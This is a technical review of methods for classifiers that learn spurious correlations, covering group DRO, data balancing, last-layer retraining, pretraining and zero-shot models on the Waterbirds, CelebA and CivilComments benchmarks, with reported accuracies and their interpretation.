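Worst-class accuracy requires only class labels, which every validation set has. Yang and colleagues tested it as a rule for when to stop training. For each model, they found the stopping point with the best worst-group test accuracy, then measured how many points lower that accuracy was under other rules. On CelebA, it was 5.0 points lower on average when training stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, and 18.6 points lower when training stopped at the highest overall accuracy. The differences were 3.2 and 13.7 points on CivilComments, and averaged 1.8 and 15.0 points over six datasets.

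The rule probably works on CelebA because the rare group, blond men, belongs to the rare class, blond people. A network that predicts "not blond" too often does badly on both blond women and blond men, and correcting this tends to help both groups. The rule would not work for a minority group in a large class that the network otherwise classifies accurately.

Worst-class accuracy is much less useful as a final score. In the CelebA validation set, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people are men. A classifier that is right on 95 percent of blond women and 50 percent of blond men has 92 percent accuracy on the blond class, so the class accuracy doesn't reveal the failure on blond men.

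### Precision and calibration

Worst-group accuracy is the share of examples a classifier gets right in the group where it does worst. It does not measure how far to trust a particular answer, such as "blond". That requires precision, which in this case is the share of photographs classified as blond that really show blond people. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, and found similar trade-offs with many other measures.

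On CelebA, a classifier can have excellent worst-group accuracy and still be wrong about most of the men it calls blond. If it is right on 90 percent of every group, it correctly labels 162 of the 180 blond men in the test set, but it also labels about 750 of the 7,535 other men blond. Only 18 percent of the men it calls blond are blond, because blond men are so rare. A classifier that was more cautious about calling men blond would have better precision but lower worst-group accuracy.

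Misclassifying hair colour harms nobody, but Yang and colleagues point out that the same pattern would be alarming in medical diagnosis, where a false positive can lead to needless treatment. Which measure matters more depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false positive, and worst-group accuracy does not take this into account.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues include expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence. Group balancing can upset calibration because it trains a network as if half of all men were blond. If such a network were perfectly calibrated on the balanced data, a man to whom it gave a 50 percent chance of being blond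 would have only about a 2 percent chance in the CelebA test set. A single calibration figure for the whole test set could hide this, so a separate figure for each group is useful.

### Ranking measures for toxicity

A toxicity classifier usually gives each comment a score and labels it toxic if the score is above a chosen cut-off. Its accuracy depends on that cut-off. On CivilComments, if the classifier's worst group consists of toxic comments, lowering the cut-off can raise worst-group accuracy without changing the scores.

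Borkan and colleagues therefore prefer measures that need no cut-off. They start from the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. They compute it in three ways for each identity, where "background" means all comments that do not mention that identity:

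| Measure | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the identity | Mention the identity | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention the identity | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the identity | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

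Together, the three values help identify the cause of a failure. The early Jigsaw classifier's 43 percent for "homosexual" in the template test was a BPSN AUC, but the word's subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.0. The classifier could tell toxic from harmless sentences containing the word almost perfectly. But the word raised the scores of all these sentences, so no single cut-off could work both for them and for the rest.

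A smaller shift can leave all three AUCs near 1. To detect it, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares comments that have the same label. For non-toxic comments it is

$$P(\text{a comment with the identity scores higher than a background comment}) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The gap ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and is zero when neither kind of comment tends to score higher. For "black", the later classifier had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 but a gap of 0.32, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless background sentence 82 percent of the time. These higher scores do no harm at a well-chosen cut-off, but they could at a stricter one. The gap can also stay near zero when a group's scores are more spread out than the background scores but centred in the same place.

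These measures also have practical drawbacks. A moderation system has to use some cut-off, but an AUC reflects even cut-offs that nobody would choose. With five values for each identity, there is no single ranking of methods. Borkan and colleagues regard having several values as an advantage, because one number can hide whether a classifier flags harmless comments or misses abuse.

If papers published all four group accuracies for Waterbirds and CelebA, readers could use the known group sizes to calculate the adjusted average, the group-balanced average, worst-class accuracy, precision and an approximate standard error for each group. Only the AUCs and calibration would require the classifier's scores.

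## What ordinary training and simple corrections achieve

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiments that established Waterbirds and CelebA as benchmarks. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on each task until it fit nearly every training image. With ERM, the Waterbirds network reached 97.3 percent average test accuracy but only 60.0 percent on its worst group. The CelebA network averaged 94.8 percent but reached only 41.1 percent on its worst group, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

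Both networks correctly classified at least 99.9 percent of the training images in every group. The Waterbirds network correctly classified every training image in its worst group but got two in five of that group's test images wrong, so it failed to generalize from those rare examples.

A toy model from Idrissi and colleagues shows how this can happen. A linear classifier receives one spurious feature, one core feature and 1,200 random numbers for each example. Trained with ERM, it classifies the majority examples by the spurious feature and memorises the random numbers of each minority example. A new minority example has different random numbers, so the classifier uses the spurious feature and gets the answer wrong. A large image network could do the same with 56 waterbirds on land, for instance by memorising an odd branch in each picture.

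### Group DRO and the need for regularization

To lower the loss on the worst group, the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with all weights adding up to one, and repeats three steps:

1. Take a training example from some group $g$ and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescale the weights so that they again add up to one.
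3. Adjust the network to lower $\ell$, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose the loss is about 2 in one group and 0.1 in another, and $\eta$ is 0.01. After 100 examples from each, the harder group's weight has grown by a factor of $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7, relative to the other group's. Gradient steps on the harder group are then larger until that group's loss comes down.

This has little effect once a network fits all its training data, because the average and worst-group training losses are then both close to zero and the weights hardly change. To keep the networks from fitting all the data, Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large weights from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or stopped training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

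| Training | Dataset | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
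| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

A network trained with a strong penalty cannot fit every training example. ERM misclassifies the rare ones, because they add least to the average loss, so the penalty lowered its worst-group accuracy. Group DRO still has to fit the rare examples, and most of its accuracy on them holds on the test set. On CelebA, the penalty shrank the gap between its training and test worst-group accuracy from 59 points to 7.

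Sagawa and colleagues conclude that, without such regularization, group DRO does no better than ERM. Their results support this for CelebA but not for Waterbirds, where standard group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Group DRO may have gained this lead early in training, before the losses fell to nearly zero.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, the same term that Ghosal and Li later used. The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. Group DRO must then push the small group's training loss about 0.23 below the large group's to make their adjusted losses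 equal. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about three points on Waterbirds and hardly at all on CelebA.

When the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is a global one, some set of group weights fixed in advance always gives the same solution as group DRO. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which fixed weights can fall short. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which every choice of fixed weights leaves a worst-case loss of 1.0, while group DRO reaches 0.6. The example doesn't show that the difference matters on these benchmarks, where sampling all groups at the same rate came within a few points of group DRO.

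### Balancing classes and groups

Idrissi and colleagues tested the simplest corrections more thoroughly. They balanced either the groups or the classes, by discarding or resampling examples. Balancing the classes requires no attribute labels in training. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for models chosen using group labels in the validation set.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
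|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.3 |
| Class balancing, discarding | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 51.2 |
| Class balancing, sampling | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 67.5 |
| Group balancing, discarding | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 71.8 |
| Group balancing, sampling | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 69.9 |

Discarding examples to balance the groups leaves 224 photographs on Waterbirds (56 in each of four groups), less than 5 percent of the training set, and 5,548 on CelebA (1,387 in each of four groups), or 3.4 percent. This method still matched group DRO, which used all the training data, and it took about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

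Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data make poor use of it. Pretraining makes the first explanation plausible for Waterbirds, since a network that already recognises birds may need only a few hundred examples to learn which ones count as waterbirds. Beating ERM is therefore weak evidence for a new method, which should also beat balancing that has been tuned just as carefully.

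Class balancing by sampling gained 6 points over ERM on CivilComments and 3 on CelebA without any group labels in training. The gain on CelebA makes sense because sampling blond people more often also means sampling blond men more often. Balancing by discarding examples from the larger class is riskier. On Waterbirds, matching the 1,113 waterbirds in the training set would leave only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that such losses explain the poor results of discarding, but they cannot easily explain the 10-point drop on CivilComments, where more than 11,000 non-toxic comments that mention an identity would remain.

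Balancing does not always match group DRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, group DRO scored 78.0 percent and the best balancing method 69.6. Idrissi and colleagues attribute the gap to the cue in MultiNLI, negation words, which helps with only a small part of the data, so that balancing does more harm than good. CivilComments fits this explanation less well, because its correlation between identity mention and toxicity is also weak, yet balancing did as well as group DRO there.

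On CelebA, ERM reached 79.7 percent in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, almost twice the 41.1 percent that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with standard settings. A strong penalty cannot fully explain the difference, since Sagawa and colleagues got only 37.8 percent with a penalty of the same size. Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates, batch sizes and stopping times, and used group labels to choose among the results. With that much tuning, group DRO beat ERM by 7 points on CelebA and by less than 2 on Waterbirds. Much of the very large gap between the two methods in the founding experiments therefore depended on how the networks were trained, rather than on the use of the average loss itself.

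Regularization matters here too. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points on average over the four datasets, and balancing by sampling lost 12. Balancing by discarding examples lost only 1.5. They explain the difference with a result about linear classifiers. On data that a line can separate perfectly, unpenalized training converges to the boundary with the largest margin (the distance to the nearest examples). That boundary can move when an example is removed but not when one is counted twice.

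*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theory of why discarding data helps. It analyses a maximum-margin linear classifier on heavy-tailed data, in which extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group then contains more extreme examples, which push the decision boundary toward the smaller group. Cutting all groups to the same size removes this imbalance, and the paper proves that doing so lowers the worst-group error. The proof does not cover deep networks, which are not linear, but the theory fits the finding that discarding data is the most stable method.

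### Retraining the last layer

All these methods change how the whole network trains. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that retraining only the last layer is often enough. An image network such as ResNet-50 first turns a picture $x$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features $e(x)$. A final linear layer combines these into a score, $w \cdot e(x) + b$, whose sign gives the answer. The paper's method has two stages.

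In the first stage, they train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set. In the second, they freeze everything that computes $e(x)$, throw away the final layer and fit a new one on a group-balanced set $B$:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(w \cdot e(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The last term penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, so the new layer can drop unneeded features. Kirichenko and colleagues take $B$ from the validation set. They keep every example in the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others, which gives 532 photographs for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. They repeat the fit on ten random draws and average the weights. Only $\lambda$ needs tuning, and the refit takes minutes.

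The next table sets the four approaches side by side. Kirichenko and colleagues took their group DRO figures from earlier papers.

| Method | Source | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CivilComments groups in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 16 |
| ERM, tuned with group labels | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.3% | Probably 16 |
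| Group balancing, discarding | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1% | 85.6% | 71.8% | Probably 16 |
| Group DRO | Quoted by Kirichenko and colleagues | 91.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% | 16 |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 16 |

Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 15 on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points. Most differences among the last three rows are too small to rank the methods, given the sampling error of the test sets.

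### Networks learn the core feature and underuse it

A linear layer cannot create information that the features lack, so if a new one classifies 93 percent of the worst group correctly, the frozen features must already have contained enough information to recognise the birds. The ERM network had learned about both the bird and the background, but its final layer gave the background too much weight.

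Kirichenko and colleagues tested how well networks recognise the birds themselves, without refitting anything. They trained networks on their own versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95 percent correlation scored 73.8 percent on the worst group of ordinary composites and 93.7 percent on the worse of the two classes of grey images. A network trained with no minority examples scored 38.4 and 94.0 percent on the same measures. Training on grey images alone gave 95.5 percent on the grey images, so the spurious correlation reduced the networks' ability to recognise the birds by less than two points.

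They also found that a network's score for a composite image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a gull adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". On a grey background, the gull's 2 points lead the network to answer "waterbird". If a new final layer cuts the forest's contribution to −0.5, the original picture scores 1.5 and the network classifies it correctly too.

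Izmailov and colleagues used the refit to test whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8 percent before the refit and 91.1 after it, while group DRO scored 90.6 before and 90.0 after. Across all their datasets, no group method beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a refitted last layer. The refit did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on a satellite-image task whose test images came from later years. Group DRO thus seems to work mainly by finding a good final layer, though it trains the entire network to do so.

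The same reasoning helps explain the role of regularization. Among the CelebA networks that Izmailov and colleagues trained by ERM, those with no penalty on large weights had the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it. Early stopping had little effect on refitted scores. Weight penalties and early stopping both seem to keep the final layer from relying too heavily on the attribute, but they do little to improve the features.

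A network can show extreme simplicity bias in its answers while its features still encode what it ignores, though not in every case. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, in which a simple digit sits above a harder picture. When the digit agreed with the label 95 or 99 percent of the time, refitting the last layer could recover the harder feature almost perfectly. When the digit always agreed with the label, the networks used only the digit and scored zero on the worst group. Refitting still recovered the harder feature when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but it was much less successful with cars and trucks.

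*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a two-layer network learns the spurious feature quickly and hardly learns the core feature at all. The networks used on the three benchmarks are much deeper and start from pretraining that has already taught them useful features, so the theorem may not apply to them even if it describes small networks trained from scratch well. Because of this pretraining, the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds does not show that ERM alone would have learned to recognize birds.

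### Where the balanced data come from

Last-layer retraining needs group labels for only a few hundred images, but those images must be balanced across groups. The Waterbirds validation set makes this easier because it has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Last-layer retraining learns from these validation images directly, whereas group DRO uses them only to choose settings. The extra data may explain part of last-layer retraining's small lead on Waterbirds.

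Refitting the last layer on group-balanced data works less well when the data come from the training set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports that this approach scored 90.2 percent on Waterbirds, 80.7 percent on CelebA and 58.0 percent on CivilComments with 16 groups. On CivilComments this was no better than ERM, listed at 58.6 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues also recommend using data that the network has not yet seen.

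LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that refitting the last layer helps even if the held-out data are as skewed as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain this result but largely withdrew it. They first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink to nearly the same point. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a refit on them might find a fairer boundary. But they found no collapse on any of their datasets, even after more than three times the usual training.

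They then varied the balance directly, setting the minority group in each class to between 5 and 100 percent of the majority group's size. They did this separately for training and for the refit, and kept the total amount of data constant. The refit clearly improved on ERM only when its data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when its data were less balanced. The earlier gains had other causes. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues had used half of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had started from networks weakened by a poor form of class balancing.

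Hill and colleagues also explain why some refits work without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability the ERM network assigned to the correct label. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one at 0.9. Minority examples tend to have low $\hat p$, so this weighting indirectly balances the groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists AFR at 90.4 percent on Waterbirds, 82.0 on CelebA and 68.7 on CivilComments, though researchers still used group labels to tune it.

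The methods also depend on clean labels. In the same comparison, flipping 10 percent of the training labels at random lowered group DRO's score from 90.6 to 72.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 89.3 to 66.9 percent on CelebA. The group sizes may explain the drop. On Waterbirds, flipping a tenth of the 3,498 landbirds on land would label about 350 of them as waterbirds. If the groups are assigned using the flipped labels, these mislabeled birds would outnumber the real waterbirds on land by about seven to one, and group DRO would concentrate on the errors.

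Balancing the groups does not protect a model if the makeup of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds between training and testing. Most of the existing methods it tested lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, even though the groups themselves stayed the same.

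### Scores in 2025 and 2026

With the same kinds of network as before, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, recent methods have raised the best scores only a little on the two image tasks. Larger pretrained networks score higher. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from October 2026, reaches 90.9 percent on Waterbirds, 90.4 on CelebA and 71.0 on CivilComments with 16 groups. The method gives more weight to training examples whose features resemble those of minority examples in the validation set, then trains once with the reweighted loss. Its main advantage is under label noise. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, it scored 85.3 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 52.2 for group DRO.

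In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report 93.1 percent on Waterbirds, 89.3 on CelebA and 78.7 on CivilComments, again with 16 groups. They save the network at several points during training, refit a group-balanced last layer for each saved version, and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Picking a version before the refit, as is usual, can mean rejecting a network with good features because its original last layer is poor.

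The improvement over the group DRO scores in the table above is less than two points on Waterbirds and less than one on CelebA, well within the measurement error. On CivilComments, the score is 6.5 points above the best earlier score that Wang and colleagues list. But they took the competing scores from papers with different protocols, so some of this lead may come from how they trained and tuned their networks.

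One of their controlled experiments supports concentrating on the last layer. They compared two versions of their training method that differed only in which network they used to divide the training data. The two versions scored 78.9 and 69.0 percent before the refit, and 90.3 and 90.6 percent after it.

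## How pretraining and newer models change the results

Waterbirds has only 4,795 training photographs, about 24 per species, which is very little data for learning to tell a tern from a swallow in every pose. Most published results therefore use a network pretrained on ImageNet or a larger dataset, and much of the network's ability to recognize birds comes from that earlier data.

### Training from scratch

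Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much the pretraining data contribute by training a ResNet-50 with and without ImageNet pretraining. They also tested a network trained only on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, before and after refitting the last layer on group-balanced validation data.

| Starting point | Trained on the task | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
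|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Yes | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Random | Yes | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet | No | | 88.7 | | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, the network trained from scratch failed almost completely on its worst group. Its adjusted average accuracy was 88.0 percent, below the 95 percent that a classifier would reach by identifying every background correctly and ignoring the bird. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 53.9 percent, hardly better than guessing, so the features contained little usable information about birds. ImageNet features never fine-tuned on Waterbirds gave 88.7 percent. Most of the information about birds that last-layer retraining recovers must therefore come from ImageNet.

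CelebA shows the opposite pattern. A network can learn hair colour from the 162,770 training portraits without pretraining, and ImageNet features alone do worse than features learned from scratch. Hair colour also seems to need far fewer examples than bird type. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the group-balanced validation photographs, worst-group accuracy was 77.8 percent on CelebA and 35.6 percent on Waterbirds.

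Pretraining also affects which feature is easier to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task, so that an ImageNet-pretrained network had to classify the background while the bird served as the misleading cue. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4 percent at the usual 95 percent correlation and 36.1 percent when the training data had no minority groups, close to the 73.8 and 38.4 percent for the ordinary task. These results suggest that backgrounds were not much easier to learn than birds. On backgrounds with no bird in front, the same networks classified at least 92 percent of images correctly in each class.

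A pretrained ResNet-50 is about as likely to use the bird as a shortcut when classifying backgrounds as it is to use the background when classifying birds. This weakens the usual interpretation of Waterbirds as a case of simplicity bias, since the network relies on whichever cue correlates with the label. The background may well be much easier to learn for a network without pretraining, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not report results for such a network on the reversed task of classifying backgrounds.

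### Larger pretraining datasets

Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 combinations of network and pretraining on each of the two image tasks. Among ResNet-50 models, pretraining on ImageNet labels worked best, but three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, came close.

The amount of pretraining data mattered more. ConvNeXt Large, a bigger and more recent network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, reached 94 percent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with only its last layer fitted to the task. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this only to 94.3 percent. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as categories, and Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features.

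Their best Waterbirds result was 97.2 percent, from a ConvNeXt Large trained on both versions of ImageNet and then on Waterbirds, with a refitted last layer. That is higher than a classifier could score by identifying every bird correctly, because about 44 of the 642 test photographs labelled as waterbirds on land actually show land birds. A network with 97.2 percent accuracy on this group is marked wrong on at most 18 photographs, so its score must include at least 26 land birds that it classified as waterbirds.

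Better pretraining helped much less on CelebA than on Waterbirds when the last layer was not refitted. After ordinary training, ConvNeXt Large scored 88.9 percent on the worst Waterbirds group, but no network scored above 51 percent on the worst CelebA group. Refitting the last layer raised ConvNeXt Large's CelebA score to 92.2 percent. A likely reason for the difference between the datasets is that, with better features, a network can classify a clearly visible bird without using the background. On CelebA, it can still use gender to classify the many photographs with hair between blond and brown, however good its features are.

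### Models that have never trained on the task

Models trained on images together with text can attempt these tasks using only a description of each class, an approach called zero-shot classification. They are not trained on the benchmark's skewed training set, so any reliance on the spurious cue must come from elsewhere.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested three such models on Waterbirds. For CLIP, which matches images with text, they chose the class name that fitted the image better. For SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a prompt, they chose the class whose outline covered the larger area. They asked Qwen3-VL, which answers questions in words, whether the picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species, and told it to ignore the background. The lower four rows are ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds,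 and the averages are plain test averages.

| Model | Trained on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3 | No | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | No | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| ERM | Yes | 74.9% | 93.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 82.2% | 94.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 90.7% | 94.3% |
| Background swapping | Yes | 93.0% | 95.0% |

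CLIP and SAM 3 scored lower on average than the 77.8 percent a program would get by always answering "landbird". Qwen3-VL came within about four points of ordinary training on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer report that its performance drops significantly without the instruction about the background, so the model uses the background unless told not to.

The comparison puts the zero-shot models at a disadvantage. If waterbirds on land were Qwen3-VL's worst group, and it correctly called all 44 mislabelled birds landbirds, the benchmark would count those answers as errors, and its accuracy on the real waterbirds would be about 76 percent. The prompt also does not explain the benchmark's conventions, such as classing a kingfisher as a landbird, which a trained network can learn from examples.

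CLIP's failure may have as much to do with the class names as with the birds. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", so a model that matches pictures with words could reasonably connect it with a picture of a lake. The same CLIP model did well on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery, where the breed names don't refer to scenery. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6 to 92.4 percent across the six versions of the task. Roder and Schweighofer suggest two other reasons for this result: dogs are common in web data, and these breeds have no strong natural link with the backgrounds.

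Their own method trains a small network to find the bird, using 287 photographs in which one person marked the patches containing it. The marking took a little over four hours. A program then cuts out every bird, fills the hole in the scenery, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds for training. Even with no minority groups in the original data, the resulting classifier scored 92.2 percent on its worst group, compared with 33.4 for ERM and 15.1 for last-layer retraining. But Sagawa and colleagues also made the test images by pasting birds onto scenery. The method nearly repeats their procedure without the correlation, so Waterbirds is an unusually favourable test for it. On Spawrious, whose images are not pasted together, its worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.3 to 92.6 percent.

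Zero-shot models do much better on CelebA. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public image-text models on the hair-colour task, describing the classes with phrases such as "platinum blonde" and "auburn". Models trained on DFN-5B, a large filtered collection of web images and captions, had a worst-group accuracy of 86.2 percent. That is near group DRO's 88.9 percent and far above the 40 to 50 percent typical of ordinary training on CelebA. Since these models never trained on CelebA's skewed training set, that skew seems to cause most of the failure of ordinary training.

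Increasing a model's size alone did not make it more robust. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image network varied. The larger network gained 2.6 points on average on ImageNet but lost 0.6 points of worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where it did worse in 16 of the 26 comparisons. The amount and quality of the training data predicted robustness better. UrbanCars pastes cars onto urban or rural scenes and adds a second misleading object. On this benchmark, models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Filtering might also help on Waterbirds, which is built much like UrbanCars, but the study did not include it.

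Researchers are also trying to correct these models after pretraining. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) reports worst-group gains on Waterbirds of roughly 4 to 14 percent over the best earlier zero-shot correction, depending on the network. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead retrains part of the model. In one version, training rewards the right answer when only the object is visible and penalizes the same answer when only the background is visible.

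### Learning a new shortcut from 500 corrections

A model trained on many images can still pick up a shortcut from a small amount of further training. Wang and colleagues show this in their knowledge-editing study, which uses the original CUB photographs with their natural backgrounds. They corrected 500 of a model's wrong land-or-water answers, then tested it on other photographs of the same species. The table gives accuracy on those other photographs for plain fine-tuning, LiveEdit (which adjusts the model's internal activity) and their own method, VICE (which stores corrections outside the model and retrieves them when needed).

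| Group | Photographs corrected | Photographs tested | Fine-tuning | LiveEdit | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, water behind | 18 | 115 | 60.9% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| Waterbirds, no water | 190 | 93 | 80.6% | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| Landbirds, water behind | 107 | 133 | 98.5% | 67.7% | 96.2% |
| Landbirds, no water | 185 | 159 | 94.3% | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 85.2% | 83.8% | 93.4% |

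Fine-tuning did worst on waterbirds with water behind them, normally the easiest combination, probably because of the corrections. Of the 125 corrected photographs with water in view, 107 had "land" as the right answer, so a model could learn from them that water indicates a landbird. Collecting only photographs that a model gets wrong tends to create this imbalance, because a model that already associates water with waterbirds rarely misclassifies a waterbird on water.

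LiveEdit was least accurate on landbirds in front of water, which is the more familiar problem. LiveEdit and fine-tuning received the same corrections but ended up with opposite biases, so the correlation in the new data alone does not determine which shortcut a model uses. Blacking out the background raised overall accuracy to 92.4 percent for LiveEdit and 87.8 percent for fine-tuning.

The study provides evidence that background shortcuts also arise in photographs where the bird was not pasted onto the background, and that the direction of the shortcut can reverse after a few hundred examples. Its figures are not Waterbirds scores. Models had already failed on the corrected photographs, a second model judged whether each background contained water, and the labels include the three mislabelled species.

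### Language models and competing features

Most published CivilComments scores come from BERT, a 2018 language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Izmailov and colleagues, using four coarse groups, found that its worst-group accuracy was 61.0 percent after ordinary training and 78.8 percent after refitting the last layer. Yue tested two newer Claude models but measured their agreement with the raters rather than their accuracy by group.

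A 2026 experiment examined more directly which cue a language model follows, using Qwen3-1.7B, a small recent model. Researchers generated short passages in which two features always occurred together. In one case, every passage was either Spanish code or English prose. They fine-tuned the model to separate the two classes, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model had learned to classify passages by language rather than by whether they were code or prose.

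They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and found that a single number for each feature, its strength $s$, predicted most of the outcomes:

$$\text{average log-odds in favour of } A \text{ over } B \;\approx\; s_A - s_B.$$

The difference in strength between feature $A$ and another feature is the log-odds that the model answers according to $A$ when the two disagree. If $A$ is stronger by 2, the odds are about seven to one in its favour. When a pair was left out of the fitting, the fitted strengths predicted its winner 92.4 percent of the time. Language and odd spellings such as "l33t" were among the strongest features, and lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest.

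When the researchers added counterexamples to the training data, the effect depended on how many they added, not on their share of the data. The number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, 56, may therefore matter more than the fact that they make up 1.2 percent of it. Adding all the passages of one missing combination, labelled by the weaker feature, was enough for the model to handle the other missing combination in 69 percent of feature pairs. The model usually failed when one feature was far stronger than the other.

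Naming the intended feature in the prompt, for example by asking for code or prose, usually moved the fine-tuned model toward that feature. Telling Qwen3-VL to ignore the background had a similar effect. In a 27-billion-parameter model, such prompts worked even when the intended feature was lying.

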